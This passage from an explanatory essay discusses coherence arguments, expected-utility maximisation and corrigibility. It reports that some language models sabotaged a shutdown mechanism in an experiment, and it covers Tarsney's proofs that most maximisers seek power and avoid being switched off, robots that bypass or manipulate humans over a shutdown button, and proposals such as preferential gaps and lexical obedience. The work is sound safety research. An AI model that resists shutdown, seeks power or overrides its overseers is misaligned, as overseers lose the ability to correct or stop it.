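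Grace then argues that this kind of reform probably makes an agent more goal-directed. She expects a reformed agent to want roughly what it wanted before, with less conflict. For example, a creature that doesn't mind whether it buys a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. A consistent agent also wastes less, so it pursues its aims more effectively. A company that keeps changing its chief executive may expand into textiles one week and cut everything outside its main business the next, and it will make little progress on either plan. AI systems that have anything like preferences probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points or clicks, so few would reform themselves into twitching robots.

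The red balls are a doubtful example, though. If the creature has no preference about buying at fifteen, and still has none when the price falls to fourteen, it has a preferential gap. It can keep that gap without losing anything if it remembers what it has turned down, so it would need some other reason to settle on twelve. The pressure to change is clearer for the gym program, which is paying for nothing.

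Consistent preferences face no such pressure, however odd they are. An agent that trades fifteen blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays, and ten on other days, has no inconsistency to fix. Its owner may still want to change it. If you wouldn't pay $13 for a red ball and your AI buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you together could have done better.

Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. Humans still show the Allais preferences after hundreds of thousands of years, although computers have sometimes quickly achieved what took evolution that long. She also leaves open whether an incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to become coherent.

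Shah replied that he had been disputing a different step. He accepted that an agent that already cares about fairly simple things would do best to maximise expected utility, but he denied that intelligence alone shows that a system cares about anything. He questioned whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cared about anything, and he could imagine a superintelligent expert system that didn't. He and Grace ended up largely agreeing that coherence may turn an agent with weak goals into one with strong goals, but probably has no effect on a system with none. Neither of them knew how strong the effect is in between. Shah has since come to think that deep reinforcement learning is more likely to produce very powerful AI than he once believed, and he now considers it more likely that such systems will have goals.

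### Health points

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo thinks nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to be an expected utility maximiser, a more basic problem that the discussion skips. If we define an agent's preferences by its behaviour, every agent qualifies. Grace appeals instead to preferences inside the agent, which she suggests are tendencies to favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo objects that this also defines preferences by behaviour.

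Ngo compares utility to the health points in a video game. A character dies when its points reach zero, and one could prove theorems about these points, such as that having more is always better. People also die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that they have health points. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also works on AI safety, replied that it would be a great advance in medicine to prove that the best way to sort patients for treatment involves such a number. Ngo agreed that the number might help doctors decide whom to treat first. But he thought it would mislead someone designing an artificial liver, who needs to know about cells and metabolism. He suspects that people who use utilities to think about the design of AI make a similar mistake, because they stop asking how concepts, instincts and desires produce an agent's choices.

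Another commenter suggested counting only utility functions that resemble goals. Ngo doubted that this would be easy, because early AI researchers had tried to translate internal concepts into formal symbols and failed badly. The tests of language models give his worry some support, since utilities fitted to the models' forced choices often failed to predict their free answers.

### Would a maximiser seek power?

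Bales, too, recognises that the representation alone predicts little about what an AI system will do. To predict that it will resist shutdown or gather resources, we need to know something about its utilities. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works out how much we can predict if we know almost nothing about them. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, although he is sceptical that coherence arguments establish this.

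His agents face decision trees that end in one of at least three outcomes. He models ignorance of an agent's goals by drawing its utilities at random, under these conditions:

- Swapping the utilities of any two outcomes doesn't change how likely the assignment is.
- No range of possible assignments has zero probability.
- The probability that every outcome has the same utility is zero.

Tarsney counts an agent as having more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. Suppose one path leads to a choice between an apple and an orange, and another to a choice between an apple, an orange and a plum. If the agent has a single favourite, equally likely to be any of the three, then one time in three it is the plum, and the agent takes the path with the plum. Otherwise the paths are equally good and the agent picks one at random. Overall, it takes the path with more options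 two thirds of the time. Tarsney proves that whenever one path offers everything another does and something more, the agent is more likely than not to take it.

The agent would almost certainly choose more power if this expanded its options in every direction. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and accidents keep each at least 10% likely whatever an agent does, so it can make its favourite at most 80% likely. More computing power would lower the minimum to 5% and raise the maximum to 90%. Any agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes would want the extra computing power, and some would take risks to get it. An agent that values only its favourite outcome would accept up to an 11% chance of losing that outcome altogether.

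The same argument gives most agents a reason to stay switched on. An agent that is switched off can't influence anything. If it stays on, it could usually get the same results by doing nothing, and it also has other options. Tarsney acknowledges that this idealises the situation.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and in those cases power may not predict anything. In one of Tarsney's cases, an agent can either eliminate one outcome, leaving the rest equally likely, or make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. With ten outcomes, the expected utilities are as follows.

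| Agent | Eliminate one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Content with anything except one outcome (1 for the others, 0 for that one) | 1 | 0.92 |
| Content with only one outcome (1 for that one, 0 for the others) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to eliminate the outcome it dislikes, whereas one that is hard to please wants to promote its favourite. Tarsney uses such cases to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the more likely choice for every distribution of utilities that meets his conditions.

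He thinks the results are more informative about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most maximisers would find such power attractive unless pursuing it required large sacrifices or they were already doing well without it. If AI agents instead live among rivals that keep each other in check, as people do, seeking power would be risky and we could predict much less from the results.

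Treating utilities as random also helps to answer Shah. Suppose that being switched off leads to one particular history, while staying on leaves nine others open. Some utility function favours being switched off, but if each of the ten histories is equally likely to be an agent's favourite, 90% of agents will prefer to stay on. Developers don't draw an agent's goals at random, though, and Tarsney doesn't claim that they do. He accepts that future agents might predictably have values that make them uninterested in power.

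### Incomplete preferences and the off switch

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues warned language models, during a series of tasks, that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish. Other models let the shutdown happen. Some utility function fits each response, so nobody could have predicted the sabotage from expected utility maximisation alone.

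Thornley has proved results about when agents will interfere with a shutdown button. As Benavoli and colleagues summarise them, an agent that prefers the button to remain unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

A useful agent's indifference about when it is shut down is easily upset. Suppose a developer makes a delivery robot exactly indifferent between delivering three parcels before a shutdown at noon and delivering nine before a shutdown in the evening. A useful robot prefers ten parcels to nine, so on a day when it can deliver ten by the evening, it prefers the later shutdown. It then has a reason to keep people away from the shutdown button until the evening.

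With Thornley's proposed preferential gaps, the robot would have no preference between three parcels by a noon shutdown and nine, ten or fifty by an evening one. It would still prefer more parcels to fewer by any given shutdown time, so it wouldn't sacrifice a parcel to influence the button. In experiments, training towards such gaps made language models less likely to give something up to delay shutdown, though most still usually did.

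Benavoli and colleagues also argue that safety requires incomplete preferences, but they mean the human's preferences. In their model, a robot tries to maximise a human's utility. It can carry out a plan, do nothing, or defer to the human, who either allows the plan or switches the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks the plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0 to her, and that doing nothing is worth 4. Acting averages 5, while deferring averages 7, because she will allow the plan only if it is worth 10. Now suppose the robot is certain the plan is worth 10, but expects her to stop it by mistake one time in five. Deferring then averages 8.8 and acting is worth 10, so the robot goes ahead without asking.

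Preferential gaps can make a human seem to make mistakes. If researchers force her to choose between options she can't compare, she may choose one today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes her preferences are complete will interpret this as error, and if it is also certain about what she wants, it will bypass her. Benavoli and colleagues show that the problem disappears if she can say that the options are incomparable and the robot models her with several utility functions. Deferring to her is then never dominated, provided she makes no actual errors. They consider it a flaw in current practice that developers usually train language models on forced choices between pairs of answers.

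For the shutdown button, Benavoli and colleagues give up continuity instead of completeness. Suppose a robot gets a bonus of 100 for obeying a shutdown instruction, and each task it completes is worth 8. Thirteen tasks are worth 104, enough to justify disobeying. An infinite bonus would prevent this, but it would also make every obedient plan infinitely good, so the robot would have no basis for choosing a useful one over a useless one. They therefore rank obedience first and use the value of the tasks only to break ties. The robot can then have complete preferences, but no number of completed tasks can outweigh obedience.

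They concede that strict priorities are harder to apply to vaguer rules. A robot that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. They also take the shutdown instruction as given and leave time out of their model. They acknowledge that an agent might give something up now to be able to manipulate the button later, which Thornley's gaps are meant to prevent.

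Wentworth and Lorell's argument that capable agents will complete their preferences affects these proposals differently. A robot that models the gaps in a human's preferences can't remove those gaps by changing itself, because the preferences are hers. But if she really has two utility functions, a contract that raised both on average would be good for her according to each of them, so the robot might adopt it on her behalf.

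Completing its preferences would defeat the purpose of Thornley's robot, because it would come to prefer one shutdown time to another and would then have a reason to influence the button. Thornley replies that the robot can avoid dominated strategies without a contract. The robot can also compare any two outcomes with the same shutdown time but none with different ones, so its preference gaps have the structure that Petersen's limit on trammelling requires. At least as many outcomes therefore remain open to it as there are shutdown times, even if it discovers new options along the way.
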